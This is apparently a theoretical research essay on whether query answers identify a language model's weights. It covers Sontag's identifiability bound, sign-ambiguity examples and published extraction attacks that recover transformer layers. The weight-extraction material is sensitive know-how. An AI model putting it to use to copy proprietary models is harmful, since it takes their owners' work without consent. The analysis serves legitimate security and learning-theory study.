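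ReLU networks are not analytic, and their rank can differ between large regions of weight space. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's functional dimension as the number of independent ways that small weight changes can alter its function. Its example network has one input, two hidden neurons, a ReLU on its output, and seven weights and biases. For some combinations of signs, five numbers describe the function: the positions of two kinks, two slopes and a starting height. The fibre then has two dimensions, which come from rescaling the two hidden neurons. For other combinations, the output is zero up to a single kink and then rises in a straight line. Two numbers describe that function, so the fibre has five dimensions.

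Both combinations of signs occupy a positive volume. An impossibility theorem for ReLU networks could therefore hold in one region and fail in another, and its author would have to show which region contains trained models. Grigsby and colleagues also construct disconnected fibres and fibres along which the functional dimension changes, so a calculation at one point of a fibre may not describe the rest.

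### How many answers are enough

Suppose a model's output is an analytic function of its r weights and its input, the input varies continuously over a connected space, and outputs are observed exactly. Sontag (2002), in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*, proves that almost every choice of 2r + 1 inputs then distinguishes all the pairs of weight settings that any input could distinguish. Sontag also constructs examples in which no set of 2r inputs works, so the bound cannot be lowered in general. Particular models may need fewer inputs. For a·tanh(bx), the bound is five, but the inputs 1 and 2 suffice.

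The proof counts dimensions. If two weight settings give different functions, the difference between their outputs is a non-zero analytic function of the input, so the inputs on which they agree form a set of at most m − 1 dimensions, where m is the dimension of the input space. For that pair, the choices of q inputs on which the two agree form a set of at most q(m − 1) dimensions. Letting the pair vary adds 2r. If q = 2r + 1, the total is at most qm − 1, one less than the dimension of the space of all choices of q inputs, so the choices that fail to distinguish some pair have measure zero.

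For a model with 7 billion weights, 2r + 1 is about 14 billion. If the outsider can choose real vectors and the model is analytic, a proof that they need exponentially many queries must rely on limited precision. Sontag's theorem doesn't show how to calculate the weights from the answers, so the computation could still be infeasible.

The theorem does not carry over directly to tokens. Prompts are isolated points, and two models can agree on all of them but one. Consider a model with a single weight θ and N permitted prompts, whose answer to prompt k is the product of (θ − j) over every j from 1 to N except k. With N = 3, the answers are:

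| Weight | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| θ = 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| θ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An outsider who skips prompts 1 and 2 cannot distinguish θ = 1 from θ = 2. A set of prompts that distinguishes every pair of weights must contain at least N − 1 of the N prompts. With a million prompts, that means 999,999, whereas Sontag's bound for one weight would be 3. The answers are analytic in θ, so the difference comes entirely from the inputs.

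Sontag proves a local version that does hold for prompts, because the argument differentiates only with respect to the weights. Around every weight setting in an open and dense set, some r inputs distinguish all the nearby settings that any input could distinguish. An outsider who already had a good approximation to a 7-billion-parameter model would therefore need at most 7 billion exact scores to correct it, provided they knew which prompts to send. The Jacobian test thus applies to token access, but random inputs are no longer guaranteed to be enough.

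### Four claims and their refutations

People who call a layer unrecoverable may have any of four theorems in mind.

| Theorem | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-identifiability | Weights that no known symmetry relates give identical answers to every permitted prompt | A proof that the answers determine the effective parameters |
| Lower bound on queries | Every method needs more than a stated number of queries | A method that needs fewer, however long it computes |
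| Computational hardness | No efficient method exists if some other problem is hard | An efficient method |
| Quantitative non-identifiability | Distant weights give answers that differ by less than the noise | Accurate recovery from answers with that noise |

If the non-identifiability claim concerns continuous families of weights, a Jacobian of high enough rank can refute it. But if the claim concerns isolated alternatives, like the sign ambiguity in a·tanh(bx), a refutation has to consider all of weight space.

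A theorem that sets a lower bound on queries has to specify the activation function and the precision of the answers, because the bound can depend on both. The neuron with secret signs needs up to 2ⁿ − 1 queries if its activation is ReLU and its inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. With GELU, the output is almost never exactly zero. For n = 20, a guess with ten wrong signs gives about −1.6 × 10⁻⁷⁹. Correcting one sign changes this to −7 × 10⁻⁶⁴, and getting another wrong moves it even closer to zero. The outsider can therefore test the signs one at a time, which takes about 20 queries instead of a million. In the 16-bit format FP16, however, the output rounds to zero unless at most three signs are wrong. The outsider again has to guess nearly all the signs, and the number of guesses grows exponentially with n.

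Computational hardness is the only one of the four that usually rests on an unproved assumption. Extending the existing proofs from specially designed networks to trained language models would require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, and producing that description may be harder than the cryptography.

Non-identifiability cannot stop anyone from copying the function, so an owner who wants to prevent copying needs one of the other three theorems. A quantitative theorem helps only if small differences in the answers matter.

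### Weights that differ by less than the noise

The quantitative theorem would state that for every weight setting in a class that includes trained models, there is another setting at least D away whose answers to all permitted prompts differ from the first's by less than δ. The distance has to be measured after using the known symmetries to align the two settings as closely as possible, because otherwise reordering the neurons would satisfy the theorem. D must be large enough to matter, and δ must be small compared with the interface's noise or rounding.

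The function a·tanh(bx) shows how this can happen when the weights are identifiable. If the inputs must lie between −1 and 1, the weights (a, b) = (10, 0.01) and (20, 0.005) give outputs that differ by at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, although one value of a is twice the other. For such small values of b, tanh(bx) is almost equal to bx, so the outputs depend almost entirely on the product ab, which is 0.1 in both cases.

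If each answer carries fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, telling apart two settings of the weights whose noiseless answers differ by δ takes about 11(σ/δ)² queries, with a 5 per cent chance of error. With σ = 0.001 and δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, that is about 1.7 million queries for a model with two weights. Under random noise, a quantitative theorem therefore gives a lower bound on the number of queries. Deterministic rounding can have a stronger effect, because no number of queries can separate two settings that round to the same answer on every permitted prompt.

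The Jacobian's singular values show where to look for such pairs. Moving the weights a short distance t along a direction with singular value s changes the outputs by about ts. At the setting where Konda found the singular value of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁸, moving the weights by 0.01 along the corresponding direction would change the 768 recorded outputs by about 10⁻²⁹ in total. That network has query and key weights close to zero and no residual connections, so this result doesn't show that trained transformers have singular values this small.

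Zheng and colleagues' BF16 experiments limit what a quantitative theorem could claim about a single block. Their recovery had a 3.1 per cent error in the worst neuron of their largest ReLU block, which is compatible with a theorem in which D is 1 per cent of a neuron's weights. But if blocks with completely different effective parameters produced the same outputs to within BF16 rounding, the recovery should have failed.

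### Scoring the existing candidates

Three published results come closest to impossibility theorems for transformers. In one of them, Lemma 4.2(ii), Carlini and colleagues prove that an unknown rotation hides the final-layer matrix.

| Requirement | Lemma 4.2(ii) | Proposition 2 (Khilar) | Proposition 7.1 (Bhattamishra and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformers of any size | One tanh sublayer without attention | One attention layer |
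| Inputs and outputs | Prompts and full logits | Unlabelled set of final hidden states | Any real vectors, one number returned |
| Target | Final-layer matrix | Sublayer's weights and width | Weights of several heads |
| Weights covered | All, if the final-layer matrix has full rank | Those whose inputs miss part of the hidden space | Those in which heads have equal scores |
| Fibre beyond the known symmetries | No | Yes | Yes, but only on a set of measure zero |
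| Matching recovery | Yes, up to the same rotation | No | Yes, in later work |

Lemma 4.2(ii) has the right form and a realistic setting, but its fibre comes from a rotation, one of the symmetries that the new theorem has to go beyond. The rotation changes only the coordinates in which the sublayers' effective parameters are written.

Proposition 2 is the only candidate that gives a large fibre without requiring special values of the sublayer's own weights, but it applies only if the prompts' hidden states don't span the full hidden space. If the model is analytic in its weights, a determinant of hidden states that is non-zero at one weight setting is non-zero at almost every setting. So finding one setting whose hidden states span the full space is enough to rule out this fibre for almost all models of that architecture.

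Proposition 7.1 is correct, but its examples resemble what Shahverdi and colleagues describe as smaller models embedded in larger ones. The corresponding recovery method is Kim and Kim's algorithm for finding the merged heads.

Henry and colleagues' theorem for deep attention without softmax is a better template. It describes the entire fibre for generic weights, including a rescaling between layers that had not been listed before, and gives the dimension of the identifiable quotient. But its setting is too simple to cover a language model.

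### Versions that the 2026 recoveries rule out

Existing results rule out several stronger impossibility claims. Kim and Kim's proof rules out the claim that having several softmax heads makes generic attention weights unidentifiable. Konda's theorem rules out the claim that stacking non-linear layers hides the lower ones, at least for single-head attention without residual connections. Bhattamishra and colleagues' algorithm rules out any lower bound above d² + d queries for a single head when the attacker can choose the input vectors.

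Zheng and colleagues' experiments count against the claim that normalization and residual connections hide a block's effective parameters. For the SwiGLU blocks, the numerical recoveries are stronger evidence than 36 successful runs would normally be, because such a block is an analytic function of its weights. If even one recovered block has full rank, as its accurate recovery suggests, then almost every block of the same shape is locally identifiable from chosen vectors. The attack by Lin, Ma and colleagues on small multilayer transformers suggests that composing blocks does not change this in general.

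The recoveries that use chosen vectors do not refute an impossibility theorem about tokens, because two sets of weights that give different outputs on some vectors may still give the same outputs on every prompt. But they do limit how anyone could prove such a theorem. An argument that used only the model's non-linearity, depth, attention or normalization would also apply to an outsider who can choose vectors, so it would contradict the recoveries. The proof must use something specific to prompts, such as directions that no prompt reaches or dependencies among the answers to different prompts.

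Researchers could look for such dependencies in a small GELU transformer with a few thousand randomly chosen weights. They would calculate the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights for many prompts, then compare the rank of the resulting matrix with the number of weights minus the dimensions accounted for by known symmetries. If the rank reached that number, with rigorous bounds on the rounding error, no theorem could establish a larger continuous fibre for almost all models of that architecture. If the gap stayed the same as they added prompts and numerical precision, they could use the missing directions to work out which new symmetry to look for.
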